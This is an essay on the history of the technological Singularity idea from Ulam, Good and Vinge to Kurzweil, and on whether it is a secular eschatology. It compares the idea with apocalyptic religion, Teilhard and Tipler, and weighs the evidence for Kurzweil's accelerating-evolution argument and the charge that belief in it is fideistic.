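# The technological Singularity as secular eschatology, and the evidence for its evolutionary argument

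## What the Singularity is said to be

The technological Singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and beyond which nobody can forecast the course of history. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects the Singularity around 2045, did most to spread the idea. His books also attached it to a much bigger claim, that evolution has been speeding up since long before humans existed and that technology is its latest stage. Critics see the Singularity as a religious story about the end of history, retold in the vocabulary of computing, and they see no good evidence that evolution has been accelerating.

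### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The first known use of the word in this sense is in Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. The remark is a single sentence, paraphrased by Ulam, and doesn't mention intelligent machines. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function neither approaches a finite value nor tends to infinity. Von Neumann may have meant that, or may just have liked the phrase.

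I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, brought machines into the idea. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine before the end of the twentieth century. In the paper's opening sentence, he claimed that the survival of man depends on building one early.

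Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University, gave the idea its present name. He recalled first using the term on a scientific panel in 1982. He put it into print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, in a passage reprinted in the *Singularity* entry of the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. He wrote that once we create intelligences greater than our own, history will reach a transition as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was complaining partly as a novelist, because a writer who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead now had to put a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

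Ten years later Vinge turned the column into a paper for a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). It named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030, a window with about four years left. He distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, which seemed to him to concern ordinary technical progress, whereas he held that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity".

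Kurzweil, an inventor of text-recognition and speech-recognition systems, came to the subject as a forecaster. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines: When Computers Exceed Human Intelligence* (1999), he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, conversing by text so well that nobody could tell it from a person. In the prologue to the sequel, *The Singularity is Near* (2005), he describes how data he gathered during the 1990s led him to the law of accelerating returns, his claim that biological and technological evolution speed up because each stage builds on the products of the last. The first chapter, *The Six Epochs*, defines the Singularity loosely, as "a future period" of change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps 2045 as the date of the Singularity and says that he uses the term "as a metaphor".

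In Good's version, the machine leaves people behind. In Kurzweil's later version, people merge with the machine by connecting their brains to computers, which multiplies their intelligence millions of times. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, treats these as two different Singularities with nearly opposite prospects, and attributes much of the confusion in the public debate to people mixing them up.

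### Three claims under one name

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine meanings of the term in the literature. They range from infinite progress, which he thinks hardly anyone finds plausible, to an inflexion point where growth begins to slow. He thinks most usage falls into three groups.

One meaning of the Singularity is accelerating change, the claim that technology as a whole improves at an ever faster pace, along a curve that we can extrapolate. Sandberg associates this claim with Kurzweil. A second meaning is the intelligence explosion, the claim that machines able to design better machines would set off a rapid chain of improvement. It is associated with Good, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky is a later proponent. A third is the prediction horizon, the claim that our present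 knowledge cannot tell us what comes next, because change is too fast or because something smarter than us is driving it. This claim is mostly Vinge's. He told *Wired* in 1995, in an interview that Elon University has archived, that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

Each of these can hold without the others. Technology could accelerate for centuries without ever producing a mind. Vinge thought this would leave us with a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbs. Machines could also overtake people without any acceleration. Sandberg shows this with a toy model, after Yudkowsky, in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises at a steady rate from far below. Observers notice little while the machines are much stupider than they are, and are astonished when the machines pass through the rather narrow human range and keep improving at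 the same rate.

The horizon and the curve are also in some tension. If we can extrapolate technology to 2045 and beyond, the future is not that opaque. Kurzweil partly admits this in *The Six Epochs*, where he finds it difficult, "although not impossible", to see beyond the event, and then describes a universe saturated with intelligence. Vinge also mixes the claims in his 1993 paper. He bases the date on the steady improvement of computer hardware, takes the runaway from Good, and adds the horizon himself.

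Eden prefers to treat these claims together. After years of conference sessions and an edited volume on the subject, he concluded that every careful version of the Singularity combines acceleration, superintelligence and a discontinuity in history. This is probably right as a description of what the proponents believe, but some of the claims could be true without the others. Eden himself gives the example of the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts the acceleration and the superintelligence but denies the discontinuity. Chaisson thinks smarter machines would be no more important on a cosmic scale than earlier jumps in complexity.

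The looseness of the term still matters. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and described it as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. He was describing accelerating change, without a horizon beyond which the future can't be predicted. Vinge would have asked whether a smarter-than-human intelligence was driving the change.

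### Three growth curves

How literally to take the word "Singularity" depends on the shape of the growth curve. In exponential growth, a quantity grows by a constant percentage per unit of time, so it doubles at fixed intervals. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as the quantity grows, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Logistic growth looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling, forming an S-shaped curve.

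Each quantity in the table starts at 1. The exponential doubles every ten years. The hyperbola grows much more slowly at first, at 1 per cent a year, but its growth rate doubles whenever the quantity doubles. The logistic curve grows almost exactly like the exponential at first, then levels off as it approaches 100.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
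| 20 | 4 | 1.25 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 32 | 2 | 24 |
| 90 | 512 | 10 | 84 |
| 99 | 955 | 100 | 91 |
| 99.9 | 1,017 | 1,000 | 91 |
| 100 | 1,024 | infinite | 91 |
| 150 | 32,768 | no value | 99.7 |

The hyperbola takes 50 years to double the first time, 25 the second and 12.5 the third. These intervals never add up to more than 100 years, so an infinite number of doublings fits inside a century. The exponential doubles every ten years, so an infinite number of doublings would take forever. The exponential is ahead until about five weeks before the end of the century, so the difference between the curves doesn't depend on which is larger.

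Sandberg writes the general case as X′ = gX^φ, where X is the quantity, X′ is the speed at which it increases and g is a positive constant. Growth is exponential if φ is 1, and the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date if φ is greater than 1 (the hyperbola in the table has φ = 2). Such growth can follow from ordinary assumptions. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg reviews, more people have more ideas, which improve technology, and better technology feeds more people, so population grows at a rate proportional to its square.

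Researchers disagree about whether anything real behaves like this. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, written for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten thought that virtually nothing does. He took "singularity" in its mathematical sense and found no theoretical reason to expect machine intelligence to reach infinity at any date. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in a comment under the post that population growth had risen from 0.001 per cent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1, which is roughly hyperbolic. Christiano has the stronger argument about the long run of history, but he agreed that economic output has grown only about exponentially since 1950 and that growth rates cannot keep rising indefinitely.

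Felten is right about the literal singularity, but the point applies to very few people. Kurzweil claims exponential growth and, for information technology, "double" exponential growth, in which the percentage rate itself grows exponentially. Double exponential growth is faster than any plain exponential but still finite at every date, and he says in *The Six Epochs* that the growth rates "remain finite". Vinge did not need an infinity either. Felten traces Vinge's use of the word to mathematics, but the image in the *Omni* column is the black hole, which interested Vinge because we cannot see into it.

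Without the infinity, Kurzweil can't get a date for the Singularity from the shape of his curve. A hyperbola singles out the date at which it becomes infinite, but his exponential doubles every ten years throughout. He says growth turns explosive at the "knee of the curve", but the knee moves when someone redraws the graph on a different scale. In practice, a date like 2045 comes from comparing computers with brains.

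The logistic and exponential columns differ by about 3 per cent at year 20, which few real measurements could detect. By year 100 they differ by a factor of eleven.

### The critique and its two parts

Eschatology is the branch of theology that deals with the end of the world, judgement and the fate of the dead. More broadly, the word covers any account of the end or fulfilment of history. A secular eschatology is a non-religious account that keeps the form of a religious one. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier used the term for the Singularity early on. In *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge, he complained that many of his friends and colleagues believed in "an eschatological cataclysm in our lifetimes", which would come when computers became the ultra-intelligent masters of matter and life.

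Teleology is explanation by a goal or end towards which a process supposedly moves. The claim that the history of life was always heading towards human beings is teleological. Evolutionary biologists don't need such explanations, because natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring now, regardless of what comes later. Kurzweil's stated mechanism is feedback, in which each stage supplies tools for the next, and this doesn't require a goal either. Yet he also gives the process a goal when he calls the spread of intelligence through all matter "the ultimate destiny of the Singularity and of the universe".

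The critique therefore has two parts. The first is that the Singularity resembles a religious end-time story, in which a transformation is close and death will be overcome. The second is that nobody has shown that life and technology belong to a single accelerating trend towards greater intelligence, so nobody can extrapolate it to 2045.

Critics often conflate the claim that the Singularity resembles religious eschatology with the claim that the evidence for it is weak, but either could be true without the other. Astronomers predict that the Sun will swell and make the Earth uninhabitable. This resembles scriptural accounts of the world ending in fire, but the resemblance does not affect the evidence, which comes from well-supported stellar physics. Without the immortality and the destiny, Kurzweil's account would be only a trend line through a list of dates. It would no longer resemble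 a religion, but the extrapolation might still be worthless.

The critics' evidential argument also applies to only some versions of the idea. It challenges a central claim of Kurzweil's version, that technology continues biological evolution. It matters less to Vinge, who bases his forecast on hardware and offers the rise of humankind as the best analogy he can find for what is coming. Good's argument has no premise about the history of life, so a reader could accept everything the critics say about cosmic evolution and still think that a machine able to design its own successor would change the world very quickly.

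## The Singularity compared with religious accounts of the end of history

Critics often compare the Singularity to religion only in passing, but scholars of religion have developed the comparison at length, mostly by setting Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec beside Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writings. These writings, from around the beginning of the Common Era, contain the promise that God will soon step in and remake the world. The comparison fits Kurzweil better than Vinge or Good. It fits the end of Kurzweil's story, in which the whole universe becomes intelligent, better than the forecasts that lead up to it.

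### Geraci's four features

Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, uses the term "Apocalyptic AI" for a group of popular science books, above all Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) and Kurzweil's books of 1999 and 2005. He finds four features of ancient apocalyptic writing in them: a world divided in two, a sense of alienation within it, a new world that ends the division, and purified bodies for its inhabitants. In ancient texts such as the Book of Revelation and 4 Ezra, evil powers make good people suffer, but God will soon defeat those powers and set up a kingdom free of evil. In these texts, sin has tainted human beings, so they will need angelic bodies to live in that kingdom.

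The ancient writers divided the world into good and evil, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil divide a person into mind and body. They value the mind and think the body holds it back. Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death. The comparison is loose, because these books treat the body only as poor equipment, with no Satan behind it. Kurzweil also resists dualism, the view that mind and matter are separate kinds of thing. In a 2017 essay for *The Guardian*, Meghan O'Gieblyn reports that he calls himself a "patternist". A patternist thinks a mind is a pattern of matter and energy that persists over time, so it could move from a brain to a computer but would always need something to run on. O'Gieblyn grants that a pattern isn't a soul, but she thinks it satisfies the same longing.

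The alienation comes from the body's limits. We learn slowly, forget quickly and have only a few decades in which to think. Kurzweil promises in *The Singularity is Near* that we will overcome these limits and that "our mortality will be in our own hands". The mood is similar to that of the ancient texts, but apocalyptic writers were protesting against injustice, while Kurzweil is unhappy with the body's design. Regret about ageing and death is also too common to be strong evidence that a writer belongs to a particular tradition.

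The new world matches the religious accounts more closely. It begins as cyberspace, where Kurzweil thinks "a virtual body will do just fine", and eventually extends to the whole cosmos. Moravec expects robots to spread across the universe and leave behind a subtler world "with less action and even more thought". Kurzweil expects "dumb" matter to turn into sublime forms of intelligence. In Geraci's reading, such authors see this outcome as inevitable and good, much as the ancient writers saw God's plan.

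Krüger (2021), in *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, writes that the last chapters of Revelation describe the New Jerusalem in great detail, whereas Vinge and Kurzweil give no precise account of what follows the Singularity. This is true of Vinge but only partly true of Kurzweil, who even estimates how many calculations per second an intelligent universe would perform.

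The purified bodies come from uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer. Uploaded people would live in robots at first and later in simulations. Moravec and Kurzweil think that enough computing power would also bring back the dead, as replicas accurate enough to count as the same people. This closely resembles the resurrection of the dead, except that the new bodies are free of decay and the old ones were never sinful. Kurzweil says we will live as long as we want, which he distinguishes from living for ever.

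Some of this agreement follows from Geraci's definition of Apocalyptic AI, which is based partly on promises of uploading and resurrection. The books he includes were therefore bound to resemble a religion that promises immortality and resurrection. Even so, not all of his authors fit the pattern. The engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains. Good's 1965 paper is not among Geraci's principal texts, and its central argument includes neither the divided person nor the new body.

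Kurzweil's own language invites a religious reading. In PBS's *Ray Kurzweil Extended Interview*, he calls biological and technological evolution "a spiritual process" in which entities become more godlike without ever reaching the ideal. In *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, a review for *Philosophy Now*, Williams quotes him as saying that a universe awakened by intelligence is "about as close to God as I can imagine."

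Others who expect superhuman machines reject religious language. The philosopher Nick Bostrom avoids the word "singularity" because of its religious associations. Yudkowsky, an atheist, called for a sharp separation between the Singularity and religion in the *Singularitarian Principles*, which he began in 1999. Krüger still finds his tone messianic, because the young Yudkowsky also announced that he was working to save everyone and heal the planet.

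### The Rapture without a judge

In Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005), a character dismisses the Singularity as "Christian mystic rapture recycled for atheist nerds". Many American evangelicals believe that in the Rapture, Christ will take living believers up from the earth before a period of catastrophe. The theologian Ron Cole-Turner examined the resemblance by comparing Kurzweil with three bestselling evangelical authors. The closest match was Hal Lindsey, who wrote *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) with Carole C. Carlson.

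Lindsey and Kurzweil both expect the great change within a generation, in stages that we can know in advance. Lindsey counted from the founding of Israel in 1948, and inferred from a saying of Jesus that everything could happen within forty years or so. The Rapture would come first, then seven years of tribulation, then Christ's thousand-year reign. At the end Christ would loosen the atoms of the galaxy and put them back together as a new heaven and earth. Kurzweil expects faster computers, then uploading, then the Singularity, then an intelligent region of space and finally an intelligent universe.

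Kurzweil discusses a suggestion by the futurist John Smart that civilisations which have filled their region of space with intelligence create a new universe and leave this one, which reminded Cole-Turner of the Rapture. This is a side speculation, though. In Kurzweil's account of the Singularity itself, people change without being taken elsewhere, which is nearer to the Christian idea of transfiguration.

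A larger difference is who brings about the change. In Lindsey's story, only God can rescue the world, technology mostly makes things worse, and people have almost no influence on events. In Kurzweil's, people build the machines that transform the world. Cole-Turner thinks this difference is real but not absolute, because people play a smaller part once machines are cleverer than they are.

Kurzweil's view that humans will bring about the transformation themselves also separates him from Lindsey more than from Christianity as a whole. O'Gieblyn describes a long line of Christians who hoped to bring about the resurrection by their own efforts. The thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon looked for an elixir that would imitate its effects. In the late nineteenth century Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian Orthodox ascetic, argued from Darwin that humans could now direct their own evolution, and that resurrection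 would be a task "not of miracle but of knowledge and common labour".

The lack of divine judgement in accounts of the Singularity is harder to explain away. In Jewish and Christian tradition, salvation depends on God's judgement of how a person has lived. Krüger points out that the writers he studies offer immortality to every living human being, whatever they have done. He finds an explicit Christian parallel only among the Universalists, an American denomination that declared in its 1803 profession of faith that God would restore "the whole family of mankind". Kurzweil grew up in the Unitarian church, with which the Universalists later merged. Krüger warns against making much of this connection, because other advocates of the Singularity reached the same conclusion about immortality.

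Without a judge, nothing in the story separates the saved from the damned, and the believer has no moral test to pass. This removes a big part of eschatology, but its absence appealed to O'Gieblyn, who had left Bible school and lost her faith before she first read Kurzweil. She had stopped believing because she couldn't reconcile a good God with so much suffering, and Kurzweil offered a redemption that didn't raise that problem. Vinge's version has no judge either, but in it a machine could destroy us, though not as punishment. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

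Some of those who believe the end is near also expect to live to see it. Krüger recounts how Pattie Maes, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected her colleagues' predictions about uploading in the early 1990s. Almost all of them expected immortality to arrive within their own lifetimes, when they would be about 70. Kurzweil, born in 1948, will be 97 in 2045. According to a 2009 documentary about him, he takes 150 vitamin pills a day to live that long.

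### From Teilhard's Omega Point to Kurzweil

Geraci argues that the hope of uploading results from the Jewish and Christian apocalyptic beliefs that pervade Western culture. This is a stronger claim than that the two are alike, since they could also be alike because both come from a third source or because people in different centuries want the same things. As evidence, he contrasts the West with Japan, where Shinto finds spiritual power in both natural and man-made objects. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori has written that robots have the Buddha-nature, and priests performed rituals when factories introduced industrial robots. The Japanese could thus treat robots as sacred without expecting them to end history.

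The contrast shows that intelligent machines don't lead everyone to an apocalyptic story. But it is weak evidence about where Kurzweil's story came from, since one other country can differ in many ways besides religion. Geraci also says that most Western robotics research does not and could not depend on apocalyptic promises. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed the subject.

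A more specific claim is that the idea of the Singularity descends from religious thought through Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit and palaeontologist. He finished his main book, *The Phenomenon of Man*, in the late 1930s, but the Catholic Church did not let him publish it, and it came out in 1955, after his death.

Teilhard's argument starts from complexity, by which he means how many parts a thing has and how tightly they are organised. Matter on Earth has become more complex over time, from atoms to molecules to cells to animals. Teilhard adds what he calls a law, that consciousness rises with complexity, so even a particle has a rudimentary psyche. When humans appear, a layer of thought, the noosphere, begins to form around the planet, and communication draws it ever tighter. In 1949 he imagined a global network of machines that would help human minds to join together.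 The process ends at the Omega Point, where humanity merges with God. Teilhard thought Christ was guiding evolution towards it, and that this was how the biblical resurrection would happen.

Teilhard and Kurzweil both treat the history of the universe as a single ascent towards mind, with technology taking over from biology and something divine at the end. O'Gieblyn calls Teilhard's Omega Point "an obvious precursor" to the Singularity. Wiley (2017), in *Theologies of Information*, says that Teilhard's six stages mirror Kurzweil's six epochs nearly perfectly.

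The commentators have made Teilhard's stages look more like Kurzweil's epochs than they are. In Wiley's list, Teilhard's fourth stage is the appearance of humankind, whereas Kurzweil's fourth epoch is technology. Krüger counts only three stages before Omega and calls the first, the origin of matter, "cosmogenesis", which is Wiley's term for the final stage. In *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, Steinhart (2008) openly sorts Teilhard's material into Kurzweil's six epochs and replaces Teilhard's "consciousness" with "computation", because he thinks it is wrong to call molecules and cells conscious. This substitution makes Teilhard sound like Kurzweil. O'Gieblyn similarly uses Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" for Teilhard's union of minds.

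The evidence that Kurzweil drew directly on Teilhard is thin. Wiley notes that Teilhard came back into fashion in the 1990s, when *Wired* and several books about religion and the internet treated the noosphere as a prophecy of the web. He thinks Kurzweil could hardly have missed this, and finds it "all the more telling" that *The Singularity is Near* never mentions Teilhard. But a writer who owed Teilhard nothing wouldn't mention him either. Wiley makes it likely that Kurzweil had heard of Teilhard, but neither Wiley nor O'Gieblyn cites a letter, footnote or interview in which Kurzweil says he took anything from him.

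The case for an indirect link is better. Steinhart traces it through the physicist Frank Tipler, who wrote about the far future of the universe with the cosmologist John Barrow in 1986 and then alone in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). Tipler argued that life must spread through the whole cosmos and that its computing power will approach infinity as the universe collapses. The final state, which he identified with God, would bring back everyone who ever lived as a simulation. He called this state the Omega Point, a term he credited to Teilhard. Steinhart thinks that Moravec and other transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome human physical and mental limits) took up ideas from Tipler, often without knowing their origin.

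The final step, from Tipler to Kurzweil, is less certain. Krüger says that Kurzweil "bluntly adopted" Tipler's ending, in which intelligence colonises the universe and realises God. The two endings are similar, and Kurzweil was writing for much the same readers a decade later. But Steinhart calls Kurzweil's theory "somewhat weaker" because its universe only approaches God, whereas Tipler's reaches him, a difference that matters to a theologian. Tipler probably had some influence on Kurzweil, but that would explain only Kurzweil's ending, not his date of 2045, which rests on computing power.

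Teilhard is also linked to the word "transhumanism", which O'Gieblyn traces to his close friend, the biologist Julian Huxley. In a 1951 lecture, Huxley proposed a version of Teilhard's ideas without the religion. The friendship and the lecture connect Teilhard to the movement's name, but Krüger doubts that the movement itself goes back to Huxley. He places its beginnings in 1960s California, among futurists, psychedelic enthusiasts and people who hoped to freeze the dead for later revival. In his view, later members chose Huxley and other respectable critics of religion as ancestors.

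Some of Teilhard's admirers object to the connection. The theologian Ilia Delio, quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Ultrahumanism*, disagrees with Steinhart's reading. She thinks Teilhard wanted "to deepen the whole biological process of life", not to transcend biological limits through technology.

O'Gieblyn also finds evidence that transhumanism descends from Christianity in the problems transhumanists debate. Early Christians disputed whether the resurrection would be bodily or only spiritual. Transhumanists now dispute whether an uploaded mind would be the same person or whether survival needs a body, and O'Gieblyn thinks they inherited this problem along with the hope of surviving death. They may equally have come across it independently, since anyone who asks whether a person could survive the death of their body has to say what a person is.

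### Löwith, Blumenberg and the origin of progress

Historians and philosophers made a version of this argument about the idea of progress long before Kurzweil. In *Meaning in History* (1949), the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that modern philosophies of history are secular versions of Christian hope. In his account, Jews and Christians had taught people to see history as a single line leading to a fulfilment. Enlightenment thinkers such as Voltaire and Condorcet replaced God's providence with human improvement, but still expected history to lead somewhere.

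Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, replied in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). "Secularisation" once meant the seizure of church property, and Blumenberg thought the word still implied that modern people had wrongfully taken their ideas from Christianity. He wanted anyone who made this accusation to identify the ideas and show how they had been taken. He also thought eschatology and progress differ in structure. In eschatology, something from outside history ends it, whereas progress is inferred from what is already happening. The idea of progress first grew out of particular successes, such as those of astronomy, where each generation could see that it knew more than the last.

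Blumenberg explained why progress can sound religious. In his account, Christianity left behind a question about the meaning of history as a whole, and modern thinkers felt obliged to answer it. They expanded their own, originally modest idea of progress until it seemed to provide an answer.

If Löwith is right, the Singularity is a late example of a very old practice of carrying religious expectations into secular thought. Kurzweil expects history to reach a fulfilment. On this view, that expectation made sense when people believed God had promised one, but it has no basis without the promise. Kurzweil need not have read Teilhard or any theology for Löwith to be right, because he could have absorbed the expectation from the modern idea of progress.

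Blumenberg's view divides Kurzweil's account in two. The extrapolation of computing power is progress in the original, modest sense, because it extends a measured trend and the change comes from inside history. Even Vinge's horizon has an ordinary cause, since people build the machine that lies behind it. The claim that intelligence is the destiny of the universe stretches the idea of progress to answer a question that data on processor speeds couldn't settle. Because it separates these two parts, Blumenberg's view seems to me more useful than Löwith's, which applies to almost any hopeful account of the future, from socialism to economic growth, and so doesn't distinguish the Singularity from the rest.

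The Christian and the worldly idea, which both philosophers treat as distinct, have overlapped historically. Krüger finds the idea that progress gets steadily faster in Edward Gibbon, Adam Smith and Immanuel Kant, two centuries before Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which supports a secular origin. But he also cites the German scholar Ernst Benz, who found the same sense of acceleration in Christian expectations of the end, including those of Columbus. Many British and American champions of progress saw no conflict between it and Christianity. Joseph Priestley, the chemist and dissenting minister, believed that scientific and social improvement was part of God's plan and that people had a duty to carry it out. An American engineer could inherit a belief in accelerating progress from this tradition without knowing whether the belief was religious.

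In more recent work, Krüger no longer chooses between science and religion. He borrows the idea of "multiple temporalities" from the historian Helge Jordheim and the scholar of religion Lorenz Trein. They hold that a society has several ways of ordering past and future at once, and that these compete with and depend on one another. The usual account, in which a religious past gives way to a secular present, is only one of them.

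Krüger applies this to the dispute over transhumanism. Secular transhumanists such as Bostrom stress their distance from religion to look scientific, while the theologian Oliver Dürr calls transhumanism a "pseudo-eschatology", which reserves real eschatology for the church. Each side needs the other to define itself against. A third group, which includes liberal theologians and Christian, Mormon and Buddhist transhumanists, thinks that technology and providence can work together. Krüger finds that these three positions have persisted since the eighteenth century, and he expects them to keep reshaping one another.

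This is a good description of the dispute, and it explains why "secular eschatology" is never quite a neutral label. It is less useful for tracing where the ideas came from. The question of whether Tipler took the Omega Point from Teilhard has a clear answer, however many temporalities there are.

Recent critics have mostly returned to arguing from descent or function. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue from descent. They trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence back to twentieth-century eugenics through the seven overlapping movements the acronym stands for, including transhumanism and singularitarianism. Huxley is important to this history too, and because he was a eugenicist and a friend of Teilhard's, he can serve as evidence for both a Christian ancestry and a eugenic one.

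The science journalist Adam Becker focuses more on what the belief offers the people who hold it. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he treats the Singularity, space colonies and digital immortality as parts of a single faith in salvation by technology. He argues that this faith appeals to very rich people partly because it promises an escape from death, an explanation that could be true even if none of them had heard of Teilhard.

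## Whether the religious resemblance counts against the prediction

Even if Kurzweil's ideas were proven to descend from the Book of Revelation, that wouldn't show that machines will never outthink people. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The German chemist August Kekulé, for example, said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accept the ring anyway, because it explains how benzene behaves.

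Critics sometimes argue against the prediction by pointing to where the belief came from. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci did this after hearing a fellow philosopher, David Chalmers, speak about the Singularity. In a piece carried by the IEET, a transhumanist think tank, he wrote that Chalmers's problem was too much science fiction. He then turned to Chalmers's argument, and only that part of the piece could show that Chalmers was wrong.

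Eden, a defender of the idea, objects that dismissing it with words like "cultish" and "Rapture of the Nerds" makes the whole debate look illegitimate and leaves the public thinking that experts disagree about whether the subject matters at all. He has a point, but the critics have a better argument that doesn't commit the fallacy.

Suppose people hold a belief for reasons that would operate whether or not it were true. They would then hold it in either case, so the fact that they hold it tells us nothing. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. In terms of probability, the existence of believers changes the odds of a claim like this:

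odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the belief arising if the claim is true ÷ chance of it arising if the claim is false)

If an enthusiastic movement would form in nine out of ten worlds where the Singularity is near, and in three out of ten where it isn't, then the movement's existence triples the odds that the Singularity is near. But if fear of death would produce the movement in nine out of ten worlds either way, its existence doesn't change the odds.

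Many people can't judge the engineering, so they go by who believes the prediction. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture*, a sceptical article from 2008, remarked that a lot of smart people accepted the Singularity in one form or another, and that the science press mostly reported it credulously. A successful debunking argument would remove that support but would not weaken direct evidence, such as what machines can do. The argument also depends on a factual claim about what motivates believers.

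### The charge of fideism

Two chapters in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection by Eden, Moor and colleagues, argue that believers rely on faith. In one, Selmer Bringsjord, an AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello call belief in the Singularity fideistic. Fideism is the view that one ought to believe certain things despite having little or no evidence for them. Their conclusion is about the believers, and they say plainly that the Singularity may still come. An earlier summary of the argument, in Bringsjord and Bringsjord's *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2011), was harsher and held that observable facts counted against the belief.

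The chapter starts by defining a class of events that are weighty, unseen and temporally removed. An event is weighty if rational people would change their beliefs and behaviour a great deal if they knew it was coming, unseen if it involves beings nobody has seen yet, and temporally removed if it lies outside the recent past and the immediate future. The chapter's model case is the resurrection of Jesus. The arrival within a century of machines vastly more intelligent than people also qualifies.

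They then allow only three bases for believing in such an event. A rationalist relies on a valid deductive argument in which every premise is at least probable. An empiricist relies on direct perception, perhaps extended by deduction. A fideist relies on at least one premise that is no more likely to be true than false. They take these grades of certainty from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, whose scale runs from certainly false, through equally likely to be true or false, to probable, beyond reasonable doubt, evident and certain.

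They test Good's argument, as Chalmers restated it, that people will build human-level AI, which will build AI above the human level, which will in turn build a superintelligence. The deduction is valid, so the argument's strength depends on how well supported its premises are.

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello focus on human-level AI, which they argue isn't certain. We can consistently suppose that human minds compute things no ordinary computer can, and if they do, no ordinary program will ever match them. Nobody has ruled this out beyond reasonable doubt, so human-level AI isn't beyond reasonable doubt either. They argue that it isn't evident either, since observation in 2012 suggested the opposite. A sharp toddler could converse better than any machine, and no machine could take the mathematical definition of an arbitrary function and write a program to compute it, even for the exercises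 in a beginners' course.

The believer could still say that each premise is merely probable. "Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" doubted even that, because more than two thousand years of work on formal reasoning, and very fast hardware, hadn't produced the equal of a mediocre novice programmer. The paper conceded that this wasn't much of an argument and added another. Anyone who claims to know that machines will exceed human intelligence must know what the difference consists in, and a search of the literature had found no account of it. The paper argued that greater speed wasn't enough, since aliens who played perfect chess by running a known algorithm on faster hardware wouldn't be impressive.

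The comparisons with a toddler and a novice programmer no longer support the chapter's argument. Language models now converse far better than any toddler, and they write programs from ordinary descriptions. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly exercise that scores old forecasts, includes a test that requires more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language specification. A commenter there thought that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, could probably pass it, and models have improved a good deal since. Vinge, replying to the chapter in 2012, already suspected that computers of the time could manage the simpler programming challenge. Machines still can't do everything people can, so human-level AI isn't yet evident in Chisholm's sense, but it now looks fair to call it "probable", which is all that the weakest form of rationalism requires.

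These results do not disprove the idea that minds surpass ordinary computers, because no list of successes could prove that a mind has no further power. But the idea was always a weak argument. Showing that it is consistent only rules out certainty that it is false, and a machine could outdo people at research even if it lacked some exotic power of the human mind.

The demand for an account of superhuman intelligence is partly justified, since there is still no agreed scale for measuring it, but it is too strict. A club chess player can tell that a grandmaster is better because the grandmaster keeps winning, even if the player can't say what the extra skill consists of. AI systems have begun to outperform people in a similar way, solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Bringsjord and his co-authors could answer that people would have solved these problems eventually,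 which would make this just another example of greater speed.

The chapter's weakest part is its standard of proof. A believer could meet the least demanding rationalist standard with three premises that are each 60 per cent likely, given the ones before, and still have no good reason to expect the Singularity, because the conclusion would be only about 22 per cent likely. For the conclusion to be more likely than not, each premise has to be about 80 per cent likely. Vinge rightly replied that pure rationalism isn't much use outside mathematics, and that people who plan for the future have to consider several scenarios and watch for symptoms and benchmarks. Whether the belief is a matter of faith depends on how likely the premises are, and sorting people into rationalists, empiricists and fideists doesn't help to settle that.

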